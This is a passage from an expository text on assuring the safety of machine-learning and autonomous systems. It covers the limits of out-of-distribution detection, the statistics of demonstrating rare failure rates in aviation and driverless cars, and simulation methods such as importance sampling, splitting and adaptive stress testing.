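Distance methods use features, the long list of numbers that represents each input at an earlier stage of the network. They measure how far a new input's features lie from those of the training examples. This works only if the features reflect whatever is new. The National Academies call deep networks "lazy" because they learn to represent only what their training task requires. A network that learned only to tell cars from lorries might represent little except size and shape. A burning car would then have much the same features as any other car, so a distance method would not flag it.

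Developers can also train an ensemble of networks on the same task, usually from different random starting points, and treat disagreement among them as a sign of novelty. The networks tend to agree near the training data and diverge elsewhere. But because they learn from the same data, they may all pick up the same false pattern and agree on a wrong answer.

Conformal prediction can set the threshold for any of these scores. Developers set aside some familiar inputs that the network did not train on and rank their novelty scores. With 999 such inputs, a threshold at the 990th lowest score guarantees that a new familiar input has at most a 1% chance of causing an alarm, provided it comes from the same source as the 999. The guarantee does not limit how many unfamiliar inputs the detector will miss, because developers set the threshold using only familiar ones.

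A related technique produces a set of answers instead of one. The National Academies give the example of a system that lists the places a pedestrian may be heading for, with a stated probability of 99% that the list includes the right one. Engineers can check this claim by counting how often the list includes the pedestrian's actual destination. On streets unlike those in the calibration data, the rate may differ from 99%.

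### What theory rules out

All of these methods depend on assumptions about how unfamiliar inputs differ from familiar ones. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) investigated whether a detector could work without such assumptions. The paper won an outstanding-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

In their setting, a training method A receives a sample S of n familiar inputs and no unfamiliar ones, and produces a detector A(S). In use, the detector meets a mixture of both. Detection is learnable for a set of possible worlds if, in every world D in the set,

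E[R_D(A(S))] − inf_h R_D(h) ≤ ε(n), where ε(n) shrinks to zero as n grows.

R_D is the average loss, a measure of the detector's errors, in world D. The second term is the lowest loss that any model h in the chosen class could achieve in that world. With enough familiar data, the detector must get arbitrarily close to this lowest loss, whichever world it is in.

Fang and colleagues prove that, for any class of models that can both accept and reject inputs, learning to detect unfamiliar situations from familiar data alone is impossible if the method must work in every possible world. This is because familiar and unfamiliar situations can produce the same input. Suppose a dark patch on a runway appears in 1% of normal approaches, as a shadow, and in half of abnormal ones, as an obstacle. If one approach in 1,000 is abnormal, about 95% of dark patches are shadows, and ignoring them produces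 the fewest errors. If one approach in ten is abnormal, about 85% are obstacles, and the detector should flag them. Data from normal approaches alone cannot show how common abnormal ones are.

Detection can fail even if familiar and unfamiliar inputs never overlap. Any finite set of examples leaves infinitely many other inputs, and the examples don't determine whether some of these are familiar. For detectors built on standard fully connected networks, Fang and colleagues show that detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital camera images meet this condition, but there are 256 to the power of one million possible one-megapixel greyscale images, so the exception has little practical value.

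These results mean that a developer cannot promise a regulator that enough data from normal operation will ensure near-optimal detection of anything that might happen. Detectors may still be useful, and the results do not give the error rate of any particular one. Fang and colleagues find that detection is learnable for images that differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style, and they advise designing different algorithms for different circumstances. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) extended the theory to the measures that researchers commonly use to score detectors.

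More recent results are somewhat more encouraging. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability so that the amount of data needed can vary from world to world with no common limit. It is still not enough that familiar and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap, but detection becomes learnable if every unfamiliar input lies more than some known distance from all the familiar ones. The detector can then accept any input within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the examples fill in the familiar region.

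Filling that region may take an enormous amount of data. If each feature runs from 0 to 1 and engineers want an example in every cell 0.1 wide, they need 1,000 examples for three features and ten billion for ten. They would also have to know the distance in advance, which is difficult in a case like Flight 1549. Its height was ordinary for a departing airliner and a checklist already existed for losing both engines, but how far the combination lies from familiar flights depends on how engineers choose and scale the features.

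### Scores on benchmarks

Researchers usually test detectors on one set of familiar images and another of unfamiliar ones. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so guessing scores 50% and a perfect detector scores 100%. FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar inputs that pass as familiar when the threshold lets 95% of familiar inputs pass. AUPR summarizes the share of alarms that are correct as the threshold changes, and it depends on how common unfamiliar inputs are in the test.

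Garov and Chaudhuri say detectors work reasonably well on such tests, but suggest this may be because the familiar and unfamiliar images in many popular benchmarks are well separated. Separation is less reliable elsewhere. Valentin, whose main example is a camera that estimates an aircraft's position on a runway, notes that simple methods often give familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlapping scores, so no threshold can divide the two cleanly.

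Testing a detector poses a more basic difficulty, according to the National Academies. Engineers need examples of novelty for the test, but they will usually want to train on any they have, and the examples are then no longer novel. Engineers can hold some back, or vary features such as the height, colour and speed of other vehicles. They can then train the detector on increasing numbers of these known novelties, plot how it improves, and extrapolate its error rate. The extrapolation is valid only if the known novelties are representative of future ones, which nobody can check before deployment. A good benchmark score is therefore evidence of how the detector handles the kinds of novelty in the benchmark, but a weak basis for certifying it for emergencies in general.

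### Why most alarms are false

Even an excellent detector produces mostly false alarms if real emergencies are rare enough. Suppose an emergency occurs once in 100,000 hours, and the detector catches 99% of emergencies and raises one false alarm every 1,000 hours. Over 100,000 hours, it will raise an average of 0.99 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so about one alarm in 100 is real.

A better detection rate would hardly increase the share of alarms that are real. If the detector caught every emergency, the number of real alarms would rise from 0.99 to 1 per 100,000 hours. The false-alarm rate matters far more, and would have to fall to about one in 100,000 hours before even half the alarms were real.

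Benchmark scores give little idea of how demanding this is. A detector that checks ten images a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it flags 5% of familiar images, as the FPR95 threshold allows, it raises 1,800 false flags an hour. To raise only one in 1,000 hours, it could wrongly flag only one image in 36 million. Developers can set the system to respond only after several flags in a row. But successive images are nearly identical, so an error on one is likely to recur on the next, and an emergency may not leave time to wait.

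A second detector can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. If both perform as in the example and the system acts only when both raise an alarm in the same hour, false alarms fall to one in a million hours. The pair still catches 98% of emergencies, so about nine alarms in ten are real. These figures depend on the errors being independent, as do aviation's own calculations. Two networks trained on the same images will often make the same mistakes. A pressure gauge and a camera are more likely to fail separately, which is a good reason to combine a learned detector with simple physical measurements.

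The tolerable number of false alarms depends on what each one triggers. A message on a screen takes only a few seconds of attention, although people who see 99 false messages for every real one may stop reading them. Needless emergency braking on a motorway can cause a crash. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2021), a draft of ISO 21448, includes a worked example of setting an acceptable rate of false activation for emergency braking.

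### Unfamiliar inputs and unsafe decisions

A system can respond safely to an unfamiliar input. A car that has never encountered a horse-drawn hearse may classify it as a lorry and keep a safe distance. The National Academies recommend designing for this kind of caution. If the vision system cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead, the car should slow down, which may also make the object easier to recognise. If the object is new and looks capable of moving, the car should give it a very wide margin.

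A system can also make unsafe decisions on familiar inputs. A network may have trained on a few wheelchair users at night and still fail to recognise the next one. Because the input resembles the training data, a novelty detector is unlikely to flag it. The network that associated snow with bears has a similar fault, since it could mistake a dog in the snow for a bear even though the scene is not unusual.

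Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions, 50 of them on unfamiliar inputs. Five of those 50 decisions are unsafe, and so are ten of the 950 on familiar inputs. A perfect novelty detector, which flags every unfamiliar input and nothing else, would raise 50 alarms, 45 of them about safe decisions. The developer could truthfully claim that it detects every unfamiliar input, even though ten of the 15 unsafe decisions would go ahead without an alarm.

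## How much evidence a claim about rare failures needs

An assessor can measure how often a system fails without knowing which situations will make it fail, by running it for long enough and counting the failures. But the rarer the failures, the longer the run has to be, and at the failure rates required in aviation it becomes impossibly long.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance that it completes n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect record, statisticians look for the p at which such a record would have had only a 5% chance:

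(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If a machine has handled 300 emergencies without failing, the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on its failure rate of 3/300, or one in 100. A machine with a higher failure rate would have failed at least once in 95% or more of such tests. The 95% describes the test and is not the probability that this particular machine's failure rate is below one in 100.

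The rule works for hours as well as trials, so a claim of 10⁻⁹ catastrophes per hour needs 3 billion hours without a catastrophe. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that many. If the fleet flew for 30 years without a catastrophe, its record would support an upper bound of 3.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, 33 times the claimed rate. A single catastrophe would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours.

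### Why testing software falls short

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA engineers Butler and Finelli asked whether anything could shorten the testing needed to demonstrate a very low failure rate. Their target was one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. One copy of a system that just met this target would run for an average of 1.1 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average, and they thought test budgets rarely allowed more than ten copies.

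Extrapolating from the bugs developers have already fixed can still leave an impractical amount of testing. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from an earlier experiment, in which one program failed on 98% of inputs with one bug removed and on 0.08% with six removed. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target with 23 bugs removed, but at ten inputs a second, finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years.

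*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) describes the same diminishing returns in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold while the estimated time between failures grew less than fourfold. Bugs that often cause failures show up first, so each later bug takes longer to find and fixing it improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once per 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and ruling that out by testing requires another long run.

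Another approach is to have three separate teams each write a version of a program, then use the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a million, independently of the others, two will fail together on about three inputs in a trillion. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more shared failures than independence would predict.

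A better result in such an experiment would not have proved that the versions fail independently, because testing can miss shared failures that are still too frequent to accept. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million. A team could test for 100 years, probably see no shared failure, and conclude that the versions were independent. It would then calculate a shared failure rate hundreds of times lower than the real one.

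Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how likely a program with a perfect record is to keep working, from the viewpoint of someone with no prior opinion about it. After t₀ hours without failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is t₀ / (t₀ + t). The program therefore has only an even chance of surviving another t₀ hours. An observer would need to see a billion hours without failure to give it even odds of surviving a billion more.

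Computers have since become much faster, so testers can run far more tests on emulated systems. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) accept that this relaxes the old limits, but warn that other doubts then dominate, such as whether the test equipment and the program that checks the results can be trusted. They also reject the fixed limits, such as 10⁻⁴ failures per demand, that other writers had attributed to them. How much reliability anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence.

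### What driverless mileage can settle

Driving might seem a more promising case, because road deaths are common overall. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety relative to American drivers. Ladkin (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, complains that they mention neither of the 1993 papers, although the reasoning is much the same.

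| Miles needed to show, with 95% confidence, that driverless cars | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do no worse than people, given a perfect record | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Have a rate known to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Are 20% better than people (with an 80% chance that the test detects it) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

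The figure of 275 million miles again comes from the rule of three, which divides 3 by the rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance, and about 500 years to cover the 11 billion miles.

Real fleets are now much larger. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that robotaxis from Alphabet's Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a driver by the end of June 2026. They had 82% fewer crashes with injuries, and 95% fewer with serious or fatal injuries, than Waymo's own estimate for human drivers in the same five metropolitan areas. The 95% reduction is 55 crashes, which implies about three for Waymo and 58 for human drivers. Chance is unlikely to explain this gap, because three crashes are compatible, at the 95% level, with an underlying average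 of no more than eight.

The record is too short to settle whether Waymo's cars are involved in fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would have been involved in about three deaths over that distance. Even a record with no deaths would have fallen just short of the 275 million miles in the table's first row, and one death would have raised the bound to 1.7 per 100 million miles, well above the human rate. Clubic notes that Waymo does not yet have enough miles to isolate fatal crashes. The national rate is also only a rough comparison, because it includes rural roads and motorcycles, while Quartz (2026) reports that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance.

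The wait depends on how much safer the cars are. If they were half as deadly as human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's formula would require about 1.1 billion miles. Waymo (2026) reports that its fleet drives more than 4 million miles a week, so the fleet could reach that total in roughly four more years. If the cars were only 20% less deadly, it would take more than 50 years. Both estimates assume a constant failure rate, which is doubtful for software that developers keep changing.

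The results for less severe crashes have some independent support. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body for American insurers, studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles, counting only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. According to ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds*, the reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, but Waymo's rate was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

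These studies are good evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer ordinary crashes than the people driving around them, but the reason is less clear. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that many people drive old cars, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. It also cites Phil Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, who argues that such totals understate the importance of unusual cases.

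For emergencies, Koopman's objection is the more serious one. If some kind of emergency arises once in 10 million miles, Waymo's cars have met it about 27 times. Even if they handled all 27 well, the record would still be compatible with failing in one out of ten such emergencies.

### Counting emergencies instead of hours

Suppose emergencies in an aircraft occur once per 100,000 hours, and the limit on catastrophes is 10⁻⁹ per hour. A billion hours contain 10,000 emergencies, so no more than one in 10,000 may end in catastrophe:

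10⁻⁹ per hour ÷ 10⁻⁵ emergencies per hour = 10⁻⁴ per emergency

By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that a system fails catastrophically in fewer than 1 in 10,000 emergencies takes about 30,000 emergencies without a catastrophe. If one emergency occurs every 100,000 hours, that takes 3 billion hours, so counting emergencies instead of hours doesn't shorten the wait for a developer who relies on real ones. Garmin Autoland's one real emergency landing rules out only failure rates above 95%, at the same confidence level.

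Staging emergencies saves time. If each takes 20 minutes, 30,000 of them take 10,000 hours, or about six weeks on ten test rigs running continuously. Butler and Finelli allowed for this exception, calculating that a system receiving one input a month could meet their target after 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. They doubted that many real systems would qualify, since slower systems usually need longer tests and someone has to check whether each answer was correct. Judging whether a machine chose the right runway, for instance, may take longer than flying the approach.

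Staged emergencies, which mostly come from simulation, also have to be independent and occur in the same mix as real ones. Thirty thousand slight variations on an engine fire are closer to one trial than to 30,000. If the tests omit a type that makes up one in 1,000 real emergencies, and the machine always fails on it, the machine could pass every test and still fail ten times as often as allowed.

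Staging emergencies provides no evidence about the rest of the flight, when the machine should usually do nothing. A machine that intervenes without cause can destroy a healthy aircraft, as MCAS did. Showing by testing alone that this happens less than once in a billion hours would again take 3 billion hours, this time of ordinary flying. Engineers can avoid most of that testing by letting the machine act only after a simple trigger, like Autoland's, activates it.

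### What prior evidence can buy

Assessors usually know who built a system, how it was built, and how similar systems have performed. Bayesian statistics lets them combine this knowledge with test results. Before the test, they assign probabilities, called the prior, to all possible failure rates. They then update those probabilities using the test results. This gives them a direct statement, such as "there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁴".

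Few assessors could justify a probability for every possible failure rate. *Conservative* Bayesian inference requires much less. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains that an assessor might be able to defend only one statement, such as being 80% confident that the rate is below some figure. Infinitely many priors fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable conclusion.

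A simple case shows how this works. Let p be the failure rate the assessor must rule out, and suppose the assessor is already confident, with probability θ, that the rate is no higher than some better figure g. The least favourable prior puts all of θ exactly at g, because a system there is the likeliest of the good ones to fail the test. It puts the remainder just above p, because a system there is the likeliest of the bad ones to pass. After n trials without failure,

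Confidence that the rate is at most p = θe^(−gn) / [θe^(−gn) + (1 − θ)e^(−pn)]

For the emergency case, p is 10⁻⁴. The table takes g as ten times better, or 10⁻⁵.

| Confidence before testing that the rate is 10⁻⁵ or lower | Failure-free emergencies needed for 95% confidence in 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|
| 50% | 33,000 |
| 80% | 17,000 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | None |

An assessor who is already confident that a system is safe can skip most of the testing. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) similarly finds that high prior confidence could reduce the test mileage for driverless cars to a feasible level. But as the last row shows, an assessor who is confident enough beforehand needs no testing at all. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point in 1993. Someone who concludes after 1,000 hours that a program will probably run for a million hours must more or less have believed it at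 the start. The safety argument then depends on where the prior came from.

Evidence that a program might contain no faults at all is especially valuable. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a program is fault-free and assumes the worst about the other 10%. After t₀ hours without failure, the chance of a failure in the next t₀ hours is at most 2.6%, compared with 50% for the observer with no prior opinion. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) treats simple protection software as possibly fault-free, but rules this out for driverless cars because they depend on imperfect machine learning. Assessors therefore cannot use this kind of prior for learned components.

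Operating experience can supply a prior too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", in which a developer starts with a small deployment and expands it as safe operation justifies predicting safety further ahead. The paper also cites work that carries evidence over from one software version to the next. Some of this work has to assume that the new version is an improvement, which may be hard for a developer to prove after retraining a network.

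### How regulators certify aircraft without such tests

Airliners already carry software whose failure could be catastrophic, and regulators approved it without waiting 3 billion hours. One could therefore object that the calculation sets a standard nobody applies.

For physical parts, redundancy reduces the testing needed to support a claim about rare failures. A test of 300,000 hours can support a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, and two such parts that fail independently will both fail in the same hour with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. Butler and Finelli consider independence a reasonable assumption for parts in separate boxes with separate power supplies, but they do not extend that assumption to design mistakes.

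For software, regulators accept rigorous design in place of a measured failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini quote the aviation industry's software guidance, DO-178, which set no numerical targets for software errors because the available methods did not give trustworthy results. They thought this meant demanding a very low failure probability and then accepting a method that could not demonstrate it. Regulators knew about the gap. *Design for Validation* quotes Brian Perry, then head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, admitting that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified.

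Littlewood and Strigini noted that by 2011 some engineers were citing their argument to defend DO-178, reasoning that regulators are right not to ask for 10⁻⁹ if nobody can demonstrate it. That reasoning is fair, but it doesn't establish how much confidence good practice deserves. If a development method has succeeded on all n of its previous projects, and the assessor had no prior opinion of it, the probability that it succeeds on the next is (n + 1) / (n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that probability is about 92%. The calculation also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and nobody has a good measure of similarity for software.

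Service history supplies some of the missing evidence. Designers of conventional aircraft can change a trusted design a little at a time and let each version accumulate years of flying. But this evidence arrives after certification, and it can mislead. The American telephone network's switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

A learned component is weaker on all three counts. Engineers cannot trace its behaviour to requirements. EASA's substitute, learning assurance, is too new to have a long record of success. The component's service history is short, consists mostly of ordinary operation, and may not apply after developers retrain it.

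Redundancy is also less effective, partly because networks often share training data. Littlewood and Strigini explain that even programs developed entirely separately tend to fail together, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 2% of inputs are hard, and each of two networks fails on a random half of those, independently of the other, and on nothing else. Each network then fails on 1% of all inputs. If their failures were independent across all inputs, both would fail on one input in 10,000. Instead, both fail on one in 200, which is 50 times as often. Rare emergencies are likely to be among the hard inputs.

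Designers can respond by requiring less reliability from the learned component. Guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry did not allow anyone to assume a failure probability below 10⁻⁴ per demand for safety-critical software, so a plant that needed 10⁻⁷ had to get the remaining factor of 1,000 from separate equipment. In the emergency case, a simple fallback that rescued the aircraft from 99% of the learned component's failures would let that component fail once in 100 emergencies instead of once in 10,000. Testing the component would then take about 300 staged emergencies instead of 30,000. But the fallback would have to work 99% of the time in the emergencies that the learned component had failed to handle.

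## Testing emergencies that have not happened

Simulators can stage emergencies day and night without endangering anyone. But if a simulator generates flights or drives at random in realistic proportions, nearly all of them will be uneventful, just like real ones. If a failure has probability p, an estimate of p from n random runs has a typical relative error of about 1/√(np). Estimating a one-in-a-million failure rate to within 10% therefore takes about 100 million runs, about 100 of which would fail.

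In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) ran a self-driving lorry's commercial planner, the software that chooses its path, through 2,000 random simulations in a little over 26 hours. At that speed, 100 million runs would take one computer about 150 years and cost about $1.6 million in rented processing. Testers have therefore looked for ways to concentrate their runs on failures.

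### Making danger more common

Testers can make dangerous conditions more common in the simulator than they are in reality, then correct for this in the arithmetic. The technique is called importance sampling. If p(x) is the realistic probability of conditions x, and q(x) is the probability the testers use instead, then after N runs

Failure probability ≈ (1/N) × Σ w(xᵢ) f(xᵢ), where w(x) = p(x) / q(x)

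Here f is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it doesn't. The weight w reduces the influence of conditions that the testers made too common.

Suppose a severe gust hits one landing in 1,000, and an automatic landing system fails in one in 1,000 of those gusts and at no other time, so it fails in one landing in a million. If the testers put a gust in half of their runs, they correct for the extra gusts by giving each gusty run a weight of 0.001 / 0.5, or 0.002. In 200,000 runs they should see about 100 failures, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.002 / 200,000, or one in a million. This estimate is as precise as one from 100 million ordinary runs, which would also produce about 100 failures.

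This works only if the testers know roughly where the failures are. Suppose the system also fails in one in 10,000 calm landings, for a reason nobody suspects, and the testers focus so heavily on gusts that only one run in 1,000 is calm. Their 200 calm runs have a 98% chance of showing no failure, so they would probably report a failure rate of one in a million when the true rate is about 100 times higher. If a calm run did fail, its weight of 999 would make the estimate about 50 times too high. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns of the same problem in tests of language models, where an estimate can collapse even though the new sampling method produces more failures.

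A partial remedy is to keep some of the runs realistic. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues, 2026) draws a share α of the runs from the suspected danger zone and the rest from the realistic distribution, so no weight can exceed 1/(1 − α). With an even split, that limit is 2. In the landing example, an even split would make 100,000 of the runs realistic, and about ten of those would expose the fault in calm air.

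Dietrich and colleagues fit a statistical model to the results so far and use it to pick new tests near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions. The model takes little compute to run. In one trial, a car braked behind another. They used speeds and distances that would be safe if the car could brake at 8 metres per second squared, but gave it brakes that managed only 3. Their upper bound on the failure probability approached the true value faster than a standard bound did. DNV, the risk-management company that employs one of the researchers, also reports tighter bounds for a small drone in *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*.

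For very rare failures, however, this kind of guarantee takes many runs, because the bound includes a safety margin that shrinks only as the number of runs grows. At 95% confidence and with an even split, the margin is about 17/N for N runs, so a tester needs about 17 million runs to get below one in a million even if nothing fails. Under the rule of three, 3 million ordinary runs without a failure are enough. Importance sampling is much better at estimating a failure rate than at proving that a system with no observed failures is safe.

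### Splitting a rare event into steps

Another method, splitting, breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Suppose the failure is a near-collision between two aircraft. Testers run 1,000 encounters and keep the 100 in which the aircraft came closest. They make 1,000 new runs by varying those 100, keep the closest 100 again, and repeat. If the sixth round's threshold is the near-collision itself, the estimate is

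1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000,000

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) gives the general formula, in which each factor is the chance that a run passes one threshold given that it passed the one before. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019) applies splitting to driverless cars. Its software sets each threshold as it goes by discarding a fixed share of the runs.

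If all the runs in a step were independent, testers could estimate the probability to within 10% with about 5,400 runs per step, or about 32,000 in total instead of 100 million. In practice, new runs resemble the ones they came from, so testers need more.

Splitting also needs a measure of how close a run came to failure. Distance works for many collisions, but it would not help much with a landing system that picks a closed runway, because the flight may look perfect until just before touchdown.

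Both methods have limits on scale. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) says that existing importance-sampling methods don't scale to systems that make long sequences of decisions in complicated settings, and proposes one that adapts its sampling as the situation changes. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) reports accurate estimates of probabilities from 10⁻² down to 10⁻⁵ in general engineering problems. A limit of one catastrophe in 10,000 emergencies is within that range, but aviation's limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour is far below it.

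### Searching for the likeliest failure

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way a system can fail, not how often it fails. Likelihood matters because testers can make almost any system fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane too late for any driver to avoid it. Engineers learn more from a crash that needs only a few ordinary events to coincide.

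The search controls everything in the simulator that would normally be random, such as wind or another pilot's decision to turn. At each moment it chooses these disturbances, and the system under test reacts. Among all the paths that end in failure, the search tries to find the one with the highest total of

log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T)

where p(x_t) is the probability of the disturbance at time t. Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so three events with a chance of one in ten each score better than a single event with a chance of one in 10,000. A run that ends without a failure loses points according to how far it was from one. Reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error guided by a score, then steers later runs towards the more promising choices.

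Lee and colleagues used this method on prototypes of ACAS X, the collision-avoidance system that the FAA developed to succeed TCAS. TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote, while ACAS X looks up its advice in large tables. A computer calculated these tables in advance from a model of aircraft and pilot behavior and from penalties for near-collisions and alerts. The tables take up 80 megabytes for ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, and 5 gigabytes for ACAS Xu, a version for drones (Stroeve, 2025, *Stochastic Dynamic Agent-based Modelling for Evaluation of ACAS and DAA Systems*). ACAS X partly resembles a learned component, because engineers choose the model and the penalties but do not write the individual decisions.

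In simulations by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which Lee and colleagues cite, ACAS Xa had 17% to 54% fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS, depending on the set of encounters. A near mid-air collision means two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In a separate set of encounters, used to compare alerts, ACAS Xa issued about half as many alerts as TCAS. The purpose of the stress tests was to find the near mid-air collisions that still occurred with ACAS Xa.

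The researchers had the prototype only as a sealed program, and they could not easily control every part of the simulator. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) explains that the search therefore chose the seeds, or starting numbers, for the simulator's random-number generators. For two-aircraft encounters, the starting positions came from a statistical model based on American radar data. The simulated sensors made no errors, and the simulated pilots always obeyed advisories, responding to the first after five seconds and to any later one after three.

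| What the search looked for | Encounters searched | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Near-collisions between two aircraft with ACAS X | 100 | Near-collisions in 18 encounters |
| Near-collisions among three aircraft with ACAS X | 100 | Near-collisions in 25 encounters |
| Cases where ACAS X fails and TCAS does not | 2,700 | 28 paths, from 10 encounters |
| Cases where TCAS fails and ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 39 paths, from 22 encounters |

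Random simulation with the same computing time found no near-collisions in the two-aircraft encounters.

Most of the failures had several causes. In one, two aircraft were turning towards each other and crossed in altitude just after ACAS X had instructed one to climb. By the time its pilot reacted, that aircraft was below the other, so it climbed towards it. The comparison with TCAS also showed a drawback of fewer alerts. ACAS X waits longer before it warns the crew, which occasionally leaves too little time when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

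The most useful finding came from encounters with three aircraft. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so an aircraft may receive a message to climb from one neighbour and a message to descend from another. It normally stays level while the others move around it. The search found cases in which all three received conflicting messages and none moved out of the way. The developers already knew of this problem, and the TCAS and ACAS X teams were both working on it.

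Fixing other failures might have caused worse problems. ACAS X could guard against a pilot who suddenly climbs into another aircraft's path by warning crews earlier, but it would then issue more unnecessary alerts in ordinary traffic. Lee and colleagues thought such manoeuvres were too rare to justify many extra alerts. They gave their results to the ACAS X team, and the results became part of the case for certification. *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* describes later tests on a prototype for small drones.

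### A search result is not a failure rate

The search selected the pilots' movements to bring the aircraft together, and it tried thousands of variations of each encounter, so the 18 near-collisions in 100 encounters do not mean that ACAS X fails 18% of the time. The search may also have missed failures in the other 82 encounters, so they do not show that ACAS X would always have coped.

Lee and colleagues give each path a number, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the two aircraft that crossed in altitude. This number is a probability density for one exact sequence of movements, so it can't be compared directly with aviation's failure-rate limit of 10⁻⁹. Countless slightly different sequences would end the same way, and the failure rate depends on all of them.

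Warner and colleagues simulated a vehicle cutting in front of a self-driving lorry and added errors to the lorry's estimate of where that vehicle was. They compared random simulation, adaptive stress testing, and a method that repeatedly trains a generative model on the most dangerous runs so far and uses it to produce new ones.

| Method | Runs in the final test | Share ending in a collision |
|---|---|---|
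| Random simulation | 2,000 | 0% |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% |
| Generative model of failures | 300 | 3.1% |

All three results describe the same planner. By the rule of three, the random runs show that it would crash in fewer than about one in 670 cut-ins under the assumed errors. The 94.6% figure measures how well the search had learned to cause crashes.

Adaptive stress testing tended to settle on one pattern of errors and repeat it, so its hundreds of collisions may represent only a few separate weaknesses. The generative model found more varied and more likely failures. Avoiding four of its nine collisions would have required harder braking than the lorry was capable of, and Warner and colleagues blamed the other five on the planner. A developer who wants to fix the planner would learn more from those five than from a precise failure rate, but a regulator setting a limit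 on failures would still need the rate.

This planner generates possible paths and ranks them by a hierarchy of rules, so the experiment did not test a learned controller. But the methods need only the system's inputs and outputs, so testers could apply them to a neural network in the same way.

### Simulators that generate new scenes

The simulators in these tests vary only what engineers thought to include, such as speeds and sensor errors. Generative simulators are less restricted. Developers train a model on video and other recordings to predict what a vehicle's sensors would record next, given what the vehicle does. A user can then describe a scene in words, and the model generates it and updates it as the vehicle steers or brakes.

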